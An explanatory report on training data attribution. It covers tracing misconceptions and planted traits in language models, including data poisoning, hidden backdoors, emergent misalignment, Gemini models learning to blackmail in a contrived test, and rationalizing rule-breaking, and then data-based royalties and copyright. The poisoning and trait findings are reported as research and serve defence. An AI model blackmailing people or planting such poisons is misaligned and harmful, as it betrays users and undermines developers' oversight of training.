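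Deleting everything the first test flagged would remove only about 0.1% of the training data, but if the publishers of those documents were accused of poisoning them, more than 99% of the accusations would be wrong. Even when a document is poisoned, its publisher may be innocent, because an attacker can plant text on a site that anyone can edit.

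## Tracing misconceptions and unwanted traits

Unlike a backdoor, the Moon claim has no trigger, and the people who wrote its sources may have believed it. Traits such as flattery or hostility can be even harder to trace, because no single output defines them and they may not be visible in the training data.

### Separating a false claim from its refutation

A page that refutes the Moon claim often quotes it first, and learning to predict the quotation makes a model slightly more likely to produce the claim. The page can therefore get a positive influence score for the claim it refutes.

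The contrast that Sindlinger and colleagues used for grammar helps to separate such pages from ones that assert the claim:

contrast score = (influence on the false answer) − (influence on the true answer)

Suppose a travel blog that repeats the myth scores 0.5 on "The Great Wall of China is visible from the Moon" and 0.3 on "The Great Wall of China is not visible from the Moon", while a debunking article scores 0.4 and 0.7. The two pages have similar scores on the false statement, but subtracting the second score from the first gives contrast scores of 0.2 for the blog and −0.3 for the article, so only the blog counts as a source of the mistake. With influence functions, computing the contrast takes almost no extra computation, because the developer can subtract one query gradient from the other and search the training data once.

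Both sentences begin with "The Great Wall of China is", so the loss on those words cancels. Most of the difference comes from the next word, which is "visible" in one sentence and "not" in the other. A document could therefore score well just by making "not" less likely everywhere, as a collection of advertisements might.

To guard against this, the developer can ask two questions with opposite answers. Someone who believes the myth would answer "yes" to "Can people see the Great Wall from the Moon?" and "no" to "Is the Great Wall too small to see from the Moon?" If the advertisements favor "yes" over "no" by 0.2 on both questions, their contrast scores are 0.2 and −0.2, which average to zero. A blog that teaches the myth should have a positive score on both.

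### A belief with thousands of sources

Even perfect contrast scores may not identify a set of pages worth deleting. Suppose 2,000 pages assert the Moon claim, 500 deny it, and the chatbot makes the claim in the same proportion, 80% of the time. Deleting one of the 2,000 pages lowers the rate by 0.008 percentage points. Deleting the 100 highest-scored pages lowers it to about 79%, which would look like a failed removal test even if the method had chosen correctly. Reaching 50% would take 1,500 deletions, or 1,500 new pages that deny the claim. Real models don't follow such a simple rule, but adding corrections may often be more practical than finding every source.

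RepT successfully traced planted errors, such as a wrong chemical symbol, which is direct evidence that attribution can trace false claims. However, those errors came from 100 fine-tuning examples written for the purpose. When TrackStar was used to trace a model's own wrong answers, few of the top passages it retrieved supported those answers. For social bias, Isonuma and Titov scored eight whole datasets instead of individual documents, and their scores agreed well with the results of retraining only when the datasets were the same size. None of these tests traced a common misconception to the individual pages behind it.

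### Using a trait as the query

An output that shows a trait usually contains a lot of unrelated material. In one experiment, a fine-tuned model recommended violence when asked about revenge, but its answer also mentioned identity checks and free-speech laws. Ordinary influence functions traced this answer to training examples about legal terms, tax relief and food.

*Concept Influence* (Kowal, Paulo and colleagues, 2026) replaces the output as the target of attribution with a direction inside the model that represents the trait. For the revenge answer, this method identified training examples about oppression, conspiracy theories and crime.

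1. Find the direction. At each layer, the model represents a text as a list of numbers, its activations. One way to get a direction for hostility is to average the activations over hostile answers and subtract the average over ordinary ones.
2. Measure the trait in a query by multiplying each activation by the matching number in the direction and adding up the results. The sum is the trait activation.
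3. Estimate how much each training example raised that sum:

trait influence of z ≈ −(gradient of the trait activation) × (inverse Hessian) × (gradient of z) ÷ n

The formula has a minus sign because a document that supports a trait raises the trait activation, whereas a document that supports an output lowers the loss on that output.

Kowal and colleagues tested the method on Qwen2.5-7B and Llama 3.1-8B with four fine-tuning datasets: insecure code, bad medical advice, extreme opinions, and math solutions with mistakes. Such data can cause emergent misalignment, in which a model trained on one narrow kind of bad answer also misbehaves on unrelated questions. Half of each dataset was harmless. The researchers ranked the examples, removed those with the highest or lowest scores, and retrained the model. Another language model then rated the retrained model's answers from 0 to 100 for evil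 or for sycophancy, the tendency to flatter and agree with users.

Removing the highest-scored examples substantially lowered the evil ratings on every dataset, and Concept Influence did better than ordinary influence functions throughout. The harm was concentrated in a few examples. Training on the full insecure-code dataset gave Qwen an evil rating of about 1, but training on a small subset chosen for high influence gave ratings about ten times higher.

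Because the researchers retrained the models, this is good evidence that the method finds examples that cause a trait. It is not evidence about misconceptions, since the ratings measured the model's character and not whether it had learned the many false statements in the medical and opinion datasets.

The method can also identify themes instead of single examples. Kowal and colleagues grouped the extreme opinions by subject using a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's activations into recognizable features. When they removed whole groups and retrained, Concept Influence again reduced the evil ratings more than influence functions did. A developer can check a theme such as conspiracy theories more easily than a list of 500 separate examples.

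### Where the faster versions fail

Concept Influence takes as long to run as ordinary influence functions. The speed-up of more than twentyfold comes from Vector Filter, a much simpler method that uses neither the Hessian nor gradients. It scores a training example by the trait activation of its answer. Projection Difference, which is slower, subtracts from this score the trait activation of the model's own answer.

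| Method | Seconds for 1,000 examples | Speed relative to influence functions |
|---|---|---|
| Influence functions | 1,161 | 1 |
| Concept Influence | 1,170 | 1 |
| Projection Difference | 142 | 8.2 |
| Vector Filter | 57 | 20.4 |

These times exclude computing the inverse Hessian, which only the two slower methods need. At the same rates, a million examples would take Vector Filter 16 hours and Concept Influence about two weeks.

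Vector Filter can overrate examples of things the model already does. Suppose a flattering training answer has a trait activation of 2.0, and the model's own answer to the same prompt has 1.9. A milder training answer to another prompt has 1.5, but the model's own answer to that prompt has only 0.2. Vector Filter ranks the more flattering answer higher. Projection Difference gives it 0.1 and the milder answer 1.3, which is more sensible because the model would learn more from the milder answer.

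Both shortcuts did well when the training data resembled the trait, as with hostile opinions and an evil rating. They did worse on the math mistakes. One solution doubles 48 where the problem calls for halving it, an error that doesn't look evil. On this dataset, Vector Filter sometimes failed entirely to find the harmful examples, and Projection Difference was less reliable than influence functions. A developer who doesn't know what kind of data caused a trait can't tell in advance whether the shortcuts will work.

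On ordinary data, Vector Filter, the method that needs the least compute, did best. Kowal and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2-7B on conversations written by volunteers, a small share of them toxic. Training on all the English conversations raised the model's score for following instructions from 38 to 67 but also raised its evil rating from about 0.5 to 2.3. Training on only the 5% that Vector Filter rated safest gave the same score of 67 and an evil rating of 0.8. The difference in evil ratings is small on a 100-point scale, though.

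All these methods need a direction for the trait, so the developer must already know what to look for. In a small test, Kowal and colleagues avoided this requirement by comparing a model's internal features before and after a hidden behavior was trained into it. They attributed the new features to training examples without using any knowledge of the behavior, and the resulting ranking placed nearly all the responsible examples above the harmless ones. The model had only 33 million parameters and its hidden behavior was blatant, so a subtle trait in a large chatbot could be much harder to find this way.

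### Traits that the data does not show

A model can pick up a trait from training data that has no visible connection to that trait. Anthropic helped discover an example called subliminal learning, in which a "student" model trains on the outputs of a "teacher" model. When the teacher preferred owls and the student trained only on number sequences the teacher wrote, the student came to prefer owls too. This happened only when both started from the same base model.

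*Phantom Transfer* describes an attack that also works between different families of models. The training answers were short and ordinary and did not openly mention the attack's target, such as the United Kingdom. But models trained on them began to name the target when asked about their favorite things.

The team tested whether filters could find the responsible examples. In the most generous test, an AI judge knew the target and exactly how the attack worked. The table shows what share of the poisoned examples this judge flagged, and how often GPT-4.1 named the target after training on the data that remained. For comparison, it includes the results of removing a random 10% of the data and of having another model rewrite every answer.

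| Target | Poisoned examples flagged by the judge | Target named after random removal | Target named after the judge's removals | Target named after rewriting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catholicism | 1.4% | 64% | 66% | 44% |
| Ronald Reagan | 2.3% | 80% | 64% | 60% |
| Stalin | 2.8% | 33% | 22% | 8% |
| United Kingdom | 5.8% | 50% | 56% | 44% |

A filter based on unusual word counts flagged between 4% and 6% of the poisoned examples. These rates are no better than the false-alarm rates of similar filters on clean data, which were 3.6% for word counts and 7.8% for a judge. Faulty filters don't explain the low rates, because both types caught every example of an ordinary backdoor with an odd trigger word. Even a classifier trained on examples of the poisoned data correctly identified an example's target, or recognized it as clean, only about 30% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing.

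The trait was easier to find by examining the trained model. When a poisoned model was questioned directly, another model judged that something was off in every test, compared with 30% of tests on a clean model. But questioning worked much less well when the preference appeared only after a trigger. A developer can also compare a model's activations before and after fine-tuning. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (Minder, Dumas and colleagues, 2025) found that the differences can reveal the subject of a narrow set of training examples. Such checks can identify a trait, but not which examples caused it.

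### What attribution found in the same data

In *GhostBusters* (November 2026), Rosser, Rajamanoharan and Nanda tested attribution methods on the *Phantom Transfer* data. They note that having a language model read the documents can work well when the behavior is obvious from the text. For cases where it isn't, they developed GradDiff, which they report can identify the planted trait without being given a description of it.

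The more detailed results come from Barlark's *Researchers Find the Ghost, Admit It Only Haunts the Lab* (2026), a summary written by an AI system, so they need checking against the study itself. According to the summary, GradDiff found four themes that match the four targets: British spelling, devotional language, US politics and Soviet history. If that is right, each set of examples leaned toward its target, although hardly any single example showed it. A filter that judges one example at a time would miss such a pattern.

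Barlark also gives results for finding the most influential examples. The study had 4,000 poisoned answers and a clean version of each. Replacing 1% of the poisoned answers with their clean versions changed how often the model named the target, depending on how the researchers chose them:

| How the researchers chose the answers | Target named afterward |
|---|---|
| No replacement | 63% |
| At random | 61% |
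| AI judge | 54% |
| MAGIC | 37% |
| SwapMagic, the study's own method | 31% |

Attribution therefore did much better than reading the answers, and just 40 answers accounted for about half of the effect. But a real investigator would not have a clean version of every suspicious document. According to the summary, the methods were also expensive to run, and early attempts in more realistic settings failed.

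A document that gives one model a trait does not necessarily give it to another. *Instilling Behavior by Not Training on Specific Random Numbers* (Long and Paulo, 2026) trained models on lists of random numbers that no teacher model had written. It used a contrast score to estimate how each number affected the choice between a target animal, such as the elephant, and another animal. Leaving out selected numbers during training could change a model's favorite animal. The numbers that worked best varied between models, and even between runs of the same model with different seeds. The scores therefore identified real causes, but a number such as 713 does not make models fond of elephants in general.

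### Replacing answers instead of deleting them

Deleting the examples most closely related to a trait may have no effect on it, even when those examples are enough to cause it. Google DeepMind's *Why do naive SFT filters for safety properties fail* (June 2026) studied this in Gemini models, with traits such as date confusion, in which the model doubts that the year is 2026, and a willingness to blackmail someone in a contrived test.

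The researchers fine-tuned the base version of Gemini 3 Flash on 10,000 prompts from Olmo 3's fine-tuning data. The trained model showed both traits, date confusion and blackmail, when Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote the answers, but largely lacked them when trained on the original Olmo answers, which came from other companies' models. For date confusion, the researchers then gave separate treatment to the 734 prompts where an answer mentioned a date, and for blackmail, to the 540 where an answer involved role-play.

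| Answers to the selected prompts | Answers to all other prompts | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini | Olmo | Trait appears |
| Olmo | Gemini | Trait disappears |
| None (prompts deleted) | Gemini | Trait remains almost unchanged |

Gemini's answers to the selected prompts are enough to produce the trait, but its other answers can produce it too. A developer who ran only the removal test would wrongly conclude that the selected prompts hardly matter. Google DeepMind suggests that when the most relevant examples are missing, related behavior from the rest of the data takes their place. Olmo's answers prevent this by giving the model something else to imitate. The trait in the second row could therefore have disappeared more because the new answers were added than because the old ones were removed.

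Blackmail had many possible sources. It increased when training used Gemini's answers to just 89 prompts, chosen because a model had refused a request. The third trait, the model's tendency to express distress when repeatedly told it was wrong, depended more on which prompts were in the training data than on which model had answered them.

Models sometimes learn unwanted behavior from training data that contains no examples of it. Koghuashvili (2026), in *Motivated reasoning can transfer through supervised distillation*, trained student models on the answers of a teacher that tended to rationalize its choices. The students learned to rationalize breaking a rule, even when they had trained only on dilemmas where either option was allowed. In that case, searching the training data for rule-breaking would have found nothing to remove.

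### The goblins and the reward

In 2026, OpenAI found the source of an unwanted habit in its models without computing any attribution scores. The models had begun using goblins, gremlins and other creatures in their metaphors. After the release of GPT-5.1, the use of "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175% and the use of "gremlin" by 52%. GPT-5.4 mentioned them even more.

The investigators first counted where the word appeared. ChatGPT let users choose a personality, and the one called "Nerdy" produced 2.5% of all responses but 66.7% of all mentions of goblins. The other 97.5% of responses contained the remaining 33.3%. Per response, Nerdy therefore mentioned goblins about 78 times as often:

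(66.7 ÷ 2.5) ÷ (33.3 ÷ 97.5) ≈ 78

The personality's instruction to be playful was part of the reason. But mentions had grown from one release to the next, so the investigators suspected the training too. They compared answers from reinforcement learning that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with answers to the same task that did not. The reward meant to encourage the Nerdy personality gave higher scores to the creature answers in 76.2% of the datasets, whereas an unbiased reward would score them higher in about half. Comparing answers to the same task ruled out the subject, such as a request for a fantasy story, as the cause of the difference.

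The habit also appeared in users' conversations without the Nerdy personality, although the reward applied only to that personality. The investigators found that mentions grew by nearly the same proportion in both conditions during training, and concluded that the habit had spread from one to the other. OpenAI also describes a loop in which rewarded answers become fine-tuning data, which strengthens the habit and produces more such answers.

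An accurate attribution method applied to GPT-5.5 would probably have identified fine-tuning examples that mention goblins, since there were many. It would have been right about what the model learned from, but little help in fixing the problem. If earlier models wrote those examples because of the reward, models trained with the same reward could write more after the examples were deleted. OpenAI removed the reward and filtered out training examples with creature words. GPT-5.5 had already started training by then, so the company had to add an instruction to its coding tool to suppress mentions of goblins.

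The evidence that the reward was the cause is strong but indirect, because OpenAI does not report training two models that differ only in that reward. Mentions fell after the company withdrew the Nerdy personality in March, but the drop could be because users no longer got the playful instruction.

### Causes that are not documents

A list of documents is a suitable explanation when a behavior depends on a few of them. Google DeepMind likewise considers attribution ill suited to behavior that any large enough part of the data would cause. A developer can find out which case applies by deleting larger and larger groups of high-scoring documents, retraining each time, and comparing the results with random deletions of the same size. If the behavior persists until almost all the documents are gone, naming what they have in common, such as the model that wrote them, is more useful than listing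 them.

When a habit becomes more common from one version of a model to the next, it makes sense to check what else changed before scoring any documents. The developer can count how often the behavior appears for each personality, product and stage of training, and compare the rewards given to answers with and without it. These checks take far less compute than computing gradients for every document, and they can reveal causes that no search of the training set would find.

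Even when the cause lies in the documents, it may be a combination of them. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) found that poisoned examples with little effect alone could create a backdoor once the training set also contained suitable clean examples. Suppose, to simplify, that neither the poisoned group nor the clean group has any effect alone, but together they produce a backdoor effect of 1. Removing either group removes the whole backdoor, so each has a leave-group-out effect of 1, while Data Shapley gives each group 0.5.

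Both calculations are correct about cause, but using them to assign blame would put half of it on whoever supplied the harmless examples. They also require looking at the two groups together, because a developer who tested each dataset separately before combining them would find nothing wrong with either.

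## Crediting and paying the people whose data was used

A payment scheme needs steadier scores than debugging does. If a company retrained its model with a different random seed and one writer's score doubled, that writer's payment would roughly double too, although their work hadn't changed.

The payments also have to add up to a total that the writers and the company both accept. Writers have a reason to inflate their scores, and a company that pays by score has a reason to choose a method that produces low ones, so both need someone independent who can check the figures.

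### A royalty based on Shapley values

*An Economic Solution to Copyright Challenges of Generative AI* (Wang, Deng and colleagues, 2024) proposes dividing the revenue from each generated picture or text among copyright owners according to their Shapley values.

1. Train a baseline model on public-domain material only. Then train a model on that material plus each possible combination of the owners' work.
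2. Find the probability that each model gives to the picture the user received. A combination's value is log(probability from its model ÷ probability from the baseline).
3. Compute each owner's Shapley value, which is the average gain when that owner joins, over all possible orders.
4. Set negative values to zero and divide each remaining value by their sum to get the owners' shares.
5. Subtract the developer's part of the revenue and divide the rest by these shares.

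Suppose there are three owners, and the models give these values for one picture:

| Owners included | Value |
|---|---|
| A | 4 |
| B | 3 |
| C | −1 |
| A and B | 5 |
| A and C | 3 |
| B and C | 2 |
| A, B and C | 4 |

A value of 4 means that the model is about 55 times as likely as the baseline to generate the picture. A adds 4 if it joins before B and 2 if it joins after, so its Shapley value is 3. B adds 3 if it joins before A and 1 if it joins after, so its Shapley value is 2. C always lowers the value by 1, so its Shapley value is −1 and the scheme pays it nothing. A and B split the payment in proportion to their Shapley values, so A gets 60% and B gets 40%. If the user pays $1 and the developer keeps half, A receives 30 cents and B receives 20.

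The developer would normally decide how much to keep, but Wang and colleagues also suggest treating the developer as another player, without whom every combination is worth zero. With only A and B as owners, the developer's Shapley value is 2.83 out of 5, or 57%. If the owners' contributions added up, the developer would get half. Overlap between owners makes each one easier to replace, which raises the developer's share, so owners of similar work would have good reason to reject this rule.

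In one experiment, the owners were Van Gogh, Monet, Picasso and Rembrandt, and the painter whose style a picture most resembled got the largest share. In another, the owners were four brands, and when users asked for logos of two other brands, Coca-Cola and DHL, the four owners got nearly equal shares. Wang and colleagues consider this reassuring because the scheme favored none of the owners, but it would still divide the owners' money among four companies that had contributed almost nothing to the logo. Dividing by the sum in step 4 discards the size of the total contribution, so values of 0.03 and 0.02 lead to the same payments as 3 and 2.

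Wang and colleagues expect the scheme to work best with a handful of owners, because each additional owner doubles the number of models to train. Small owners' shares would also be tiny and noisy. A company could reduce the computation by calculating shares for a random sample of transactions and applying the average shares to all its revenue.

### Royalties or flat fees

A flat fee for training data requires no attribution. *Computational Copyright* (2023) acknowledges that one-time licensing is technically simpler but objects that it doesn't provide the recurring payments, proportional to use, that have stabilized the digital music business. Whether royalties are better depends partly on how accurate the attribution scores are.

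Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *What's a Credit Worth?*, derive a rule for combining the two. They first measure how informative a creator's scores are:

informativeness = (covariance of score and true contribution) ÷ (variance of score)

The royalty rate is then the informativeness divided by the creator's aversion to risk, with a minimum of 0 and a maximum of 1. If a catalog's true contribution has a variance of 1 from month to month and measurement noise adds a variance of 3, the informativeness is 0.25. A creator with a risk aversion of 1 would get 25% of the revenue that the scores attribute to the catalog, and one with a risk aversion of 2 would get 12.5%. A fixed fee covers whatever else the creator needs to accept the contract.

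The rule assumes that someone, such as a regulator, wants payments to follow contributions. Zhang and colleagues prove that, in their model, a platform interested only in profit would always choose to pay creators a flat fee, because a royalty would require it to compensate them for the risk.

They then tested current methods on a music generator trained on 22 creators' catalogs. They measured true contributions by removing one whole catalog at a time. With EK-FAC, higher scores tended to go with smaller true contributions for 6 of the 22 creators. With D-TRAK, a version of TRAK for diffusion models, this happened for 3. A flat fee was the better choice for nearly every creator, and a second experiment with 100 catalogs of melodies and harmonies led to the same conclusion. This is direct evidence against basing royalties on these scores at present, though the models were much smaller than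 commercial ones.

### What the music industry is trying

In September 2024, the German music rights society GEMA introduced a licence for generative AI whose price can be set without influence scores. According to GEMA's *Two components*, an AI company pays 30% of its net income from the model, with a minimum royalty that depends on how much music the model generates. A second component covers later uses of the generated music, such as background music in a shop. These rules determine the total the company owes, but not how to divide it among composers.

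The Swedish society STIM requires companies that take its AI music licence to use attribution technology from a neutral third party, and its preferred provider is Sureel, according to CISAC's *STIM launches world’s first collective AI music licence*. Songwriters earn money both from training and from the later use of generated songs. Desmarais (2025) reported in September that STIM had signed an agreement with Songfox, a Stockholm start-up whose users make AI-generated songs.

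STIM says that Sureel's technology can trace each output to the works that influenced it, and that this makes revenues auditable in real time. The announcement includes no error rates or retraining tests to support this claim. An auditor could confirm that Songfox paid according to Sureel's scores without learning whether the scores were right. STIM has limited the possible damage by starting with two start-ups and a small part of its repertoire.

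Other companies avoid the measurement problem by dividing payments according to each contributor's share of the dataset. Water & Music's *How music AI attribution actually works* lists LANDR, Source Audio and Lemonaide in this group, and Musical AI, Sureel and Soundverse as companies that promise to track influence within the model. When payment depends on dataset share, someone who supplied 200 of 10,000 tracks gets 2% of the money, whatever the model generates. Anyone with the list of tracks can check that figure, but the rule rewards quantity, and a distinctive musician earns no more per track than someone who supplies filler.

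Before anyone decides how to divide the payments, licensing can also settle whether a company may use the music. Bloomberg Government's *AI-Generated Music Poses Legal Quandaries Around Transparency* describes deals that allow the company Klay to train exclusively on licensed music.

### Attribution decay

In a study published in *Nature Communications* in August 2026, Zheng Dai and David Gifford of MIT built image generators from which they could remove any one artist's influence exactly, without retraining. They found that removing an artist often made no visible difference, which is a more basic problem for payments based on influence.

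An earlier paper, *Ablation Based Counterfactuals* (Dai and Gifford, 2024), explains the design. The generator is an ensemble of separately trained diffusion models, and it averages their predictions at every step. Suppose it has four models, and each artist's work is used to train two of them. There are six possible pairs, so six artists can each have a different one. To remove an artist whose work was used to train models 1 and 2, the researchers switch those off and generate the picture again from the same random noise with models 3 and 4. Every other artist's work was used to train at least one of the remaining two. With 22 models and each artist's work in 11 of them, there are 705,432 possible combinations.

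Switching off half the models also discards part of what the generator learned from everyone else, which can change the picture too. The test is therefore more likely to overstate an artist's effect than to understate it. If the picture stays the same, that is strong evidence that this generator didn't need that artist's work to produce it.

MIT's *When AI art has no author* (2026) describes a study by Dai and Gifford that used 24 ensembles trained on 256 to more than 160,000 images from seven public collections. For each picture, they measured the counterfactual radius, the distance between the picture and the most different version produced by any single removal from the training data. The radius shrank as the training set grew, following a power law, so each tenfold increase in data reduced it by about the same factor. Dai and Gifford call this attribution decay. It also appeared in models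 that follow text prompts, with four measures of similarity, and when the researchers always removed the same fraction of the data.

To check that the ensembles weren't causing the decay, the researchers also trained 1,282 separate models at small scale, and the decay appeared in those too. Kaptur's *Can AI images be traced back to their sources*, a commentary for the photography trade, says that these models were trained on small sets of handwritten digits and that the results confirmed that switching off parts gives the same answer as retraining.

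The 2024 paper made a similar comparison less directly. For each of 1,024 pictures, the researchers checked whether the eight most influential training images included any of the eight that looked most like the output. They found at least one match for 272 pictures when they switched off models and for 283 when they retrained, compared with about 159 expected by chance. The two procedures agree with visual similarity about equally often, but they may not identify the same images.

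Decay also appeared when the researchers removed every image of a person or every work by an artist. In one example Kaptur describes, from a model trained on 1,336 artworks, the closest match to a generated picture was a fifteenth-century painting, probably by Robert Campin or Rogier van der Weyden. The picture changed substantially when the researchers removed all of Campin's art. In Kaptur's other example, from a model trained on 50,000 artworks, the closest match was by Thomas Jones, and removing all his work changed the generated picture almost not at all.

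Dai and Gifford also measured how often the training image that looks most like an output is the wrong source. This false attribution rate rose toward 100% as training sets grew, and with tens of thousands of images the closest match was almost never the real cause. Some of the increase was unavoidable, because when no removal from the training set changes the output much, the output hardly has a single cause. Still, a resemblance between an artist's picture and a generated one is poor evidence that the first influenced the second.

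The largest training set tested had 162,770 images, while commercial generators train on around a billion. If the effect of a single source keeps shrinking as training sets grow, it would usually be even smaller in those generators. The exceptions are near-copies of training images, which commercial generators still produce about once in a million outputs. According to MIT, it is an open question whether language models show the same decay.

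### Does no effect mean no credit?

Dai argues that if an output stays the same when any single piece of data is removed, it makes little sense to attribute the output to any of the pieces. That is reasonable for each piece on its own, but it doesn't follow that the pieces deserve nothing as a group.

Suppose 1,000 artists have painted haystacks, and a model needs the work of any 500 of them to draw a convincing haystack. Removing any one artist changes nothing, so each has a leave-one-out effect of zero, but removing all of them leaves a model that can't draw haystacks. Dai acknowledged this problem in an interview with Yavuz (2026) for *‘Attribution decay’ complicates the picture of AI-generated images, scientists find*, saying that removing every piece of artwork would leave no model at all. In the haystack example, Data Shapley would give each artist a thousandth of the value.

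Shapley values avoid giving each artist zero credit because they average an artist's effect over training sets of every size, including the small ones in which Dai and Gifford found that one artist can matter a lot. A company could object that results for small sets are irrelevant because it never trained on one. The artists could reply that the company's model depends on them collectively and that each can claim a part. More accurate measurements of a single source's effect would not settle this disagreement, because it is about fairness.

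A fair division of credit would produce some decay anyway. If credit for a picture should be split equally among a million similar photographs, each gets a millionth, but nobody can measure an effect that small. The study is therefore a good argument against calculating a separate royalty for every artist and every picture, but a weak argument against paying artists at all.

A company could instead measure the effect of large groups of training examples, then split each group's payment among its contributors using a simpler rule. *GUDA* estimates the effect of removing a group of images by briefly training the finished model further, which avoids retraining it from scratch for every group.

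A rule that paid only for effects traced to a single source would also encourage companies to train on more people's work. Dai calls it ironic that, if training counts as infringement, "the more infringement you do, the less infringing the output is."

### How contributors can raise their scores

Once scores determine payments, contributors can profit by changing how they submit their data. Burnat and Davidson (2026), in *Quotient Semivalues for False-Name-Resistant Data Attribution*, give an example in which no data is copied. Two providers' data is worth 1 together and nothing apart, so each provider has a Shapley value of 1/2. One provider then splits its data between two accounts so that the data has no value unless all three accounts are included. Each account gets 1/3, so that provider receives 2/3, and with nine accounts it would receive 9/10.

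Burnat and Davidson prove that no scheme can both pay exact Shapley values to the accounts as reported and prevent anyone from gaining by opening more accounts. Data Banzhaf can also reward opening more accounts if the scheme divides a fixed sum in proportion to scores. In a market with one other account, a provider with three accounts gets 75% of the sum because all four accounts have equal scores, even though the provider's total score falls from 1/2 with one or two accounts to 3/8 with three.

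Burnat and Davidson propose a defense that groups copies and near-copies together and values each group as one player. In tests with artificial data, contributors who submitted duplicates under several names received 1.74 times the honest payment under ordinary Shapley values and 0.96 times with the defense. Grouping similar data can't detect a provider who splits entirely different material between accounts, so the scheme also has to verify who owns each account.

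Contributors can also alter their data to increase their payments. In *Adversarial Attacks on Data Attribution*, Wang and colleagues tested a scheme that pays for the 100 highest-scored training examples for each query. Small changes to a contributor's images raised that contributor's share of the payments to between 1.9 and 6.4 times its original level. In the most effective case, a contributor of about 1% of the data went from 1% of the payments to 6.3%. For a small text generator, the share rose to 2.6 times the original. Random changes of the same size never raised the share by more than about a third.

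One of the two attacks works because many attribution methods give high scores to unusual examples. The attacker doesn't need access to the training data or the model's parameters. A company could screen for suspicious examples, but it might then penalize musicians or writers whose work really is unusual.

The company can also influence payments through its choice of attribution method. Zhang and colleagues found that two methods could rank musicians similarly but give scores that differed by orders of magnitude. If a contract pays a fixed amount per point, the choice of method could affect payments more than anything the musicians do. The contract should therefore specify the method, its settings and the test queries in advance.

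### Checking scores from outside

A musician who doubts a payment usually can't inspect the model. *Exploring Training Data Attribution under Limited Access Constraints* (Zhang, Deng and colleagues, 2025) tested whether an outsider could train a stand-in model on the same data and use it to compute TRAK scores. The table shows how well those scores predicted the behavior of retrained versions of the original model.

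| Original model | Stand-in | Stand-in's size relative to the original | Linear datamodeling score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image classifier (ResNet-9) | Same design | 100% | 0.32 |
| Image classifier (ResNet-9) | Tiny network of similar design | 1.5% | 0.21 |
| Image classifier (ResNet-9) | ResNet-18 | 231% | 0.10 |
| Music Transformer | Same design | 100% | 0.46 |
| Music Transformer | Half as many layers | 52% | 0.45 |
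| GPT-2 | Same design | 100% | 0.17 |
| GPT-2 | DistilGPT2 | 66% | 0.16 |
| GPT-2 | Very small GPT-2 | 3% | 0.10 |

A stand-in model can be much smaller than the original if its design is similar, but a larger network with a different design did badly. Training the stand-in to imitate the original's outputs made little difference. An outsider who can only query a commercial music generator and doesn't know its design would therefore have little basis for choosing a stand-in.

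The study also assumes the outsider has the full training set, which companies seldom release. Outside checks are more realistic if the licence requires the company to give an auditor the training data and the model.

Credit is easier to check when a chatbot looks up documents before answering, because it can link to them. *Attribution in the Age of AI* (2026), an essay from Creative Commons, presents this as a reason for optimism, though it cites a study in which leading search-enabled models gave no sources for more than 30% of responses. Such links credit the documents that the chatbot retrieved or that support its claims, but not the writers whose work it was trained on.

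### Influence is not copying

A work can influence a model without the model copying it, and copyright law mainly covers copying. McBrearty (2026), in *AI Music Attribution Is Not Copyright Clearance*, says that tools that pay artists for influence make no sense as copyright law, but adds that this may not matter if the industry agrees to use them.

Courts can instead ask whether someone can get the work out of the model. To check whether a chatbot can continue a song from its first line, for example, a court needs only the chatbot's output and the original lyrics, and nobody has to compute gradients or retrain the model. Lemley and Cooper (2026), in *Probabilistic “Copies” in Generative AI Models*, expect courts to decide that a language model contains a copy of a work only if extracting it is straightforward. They find this unsatisfying as policy but think it is the most likely result under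 current law.

Courts have not yet settled whether a model contains copies of the works it was trained on. A German court found in November 2025 that ChatGPT contained copies of song lyrics, while a British court found that the image generator Stable Diffusion was not an infringing copy of the images it was trained on. According to Lemley and Cooper, American courts have yet to confront the question. *We Should Separate Memorization from Copyright* (2026) notes that the German court relied heavily on computer science research, although the relationship between memorization in a model and copying in law is still unclear. One difficulty is that a model's outputs vary. A model that reproduces a song in one of every ten attempts seems to contain it, but that is harder to say of a model that needs a billion attempts.

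Measuring influence and testing for extraction can lead to opposite conclusions about the same data. If 500 websites carry the same lyrics, each site has a leave-one-out effect of about zero, even though the model may recite the song perfectly. Conversely, a guitarist's recordings might have a large effect on a model's style even if nobody can extract a single bar of them.

Attribution decay is a weaker defense against copyright claims when the training data contains other copies of a work. A company could show that an output stays the same without a certain file and argue that the model never needed access to the work, but removing that file doesn't remove the other copies. Yavuz raises the case of David Hockney's painting *A Bigger Splash*, and Dai replies that a model trained without it might still produce something similar from parodies and other traces. Yavuz adds that even if nobody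 can attribute an output, the company may still be liable for how it trained the model.

Some claims for compensation depend on neither influence nor extraction. In *Kadrey v. Meta*, an American judge wrote in 2025 that harm from flooding a market with competing works would often decide whether training is fair use. He still ruled for Meta because the authors had not made that argument. Another judge had rejected the same argument two days earlier. Authors who make this argument would need evidence about sales and licence fees, which no attribution method provides.
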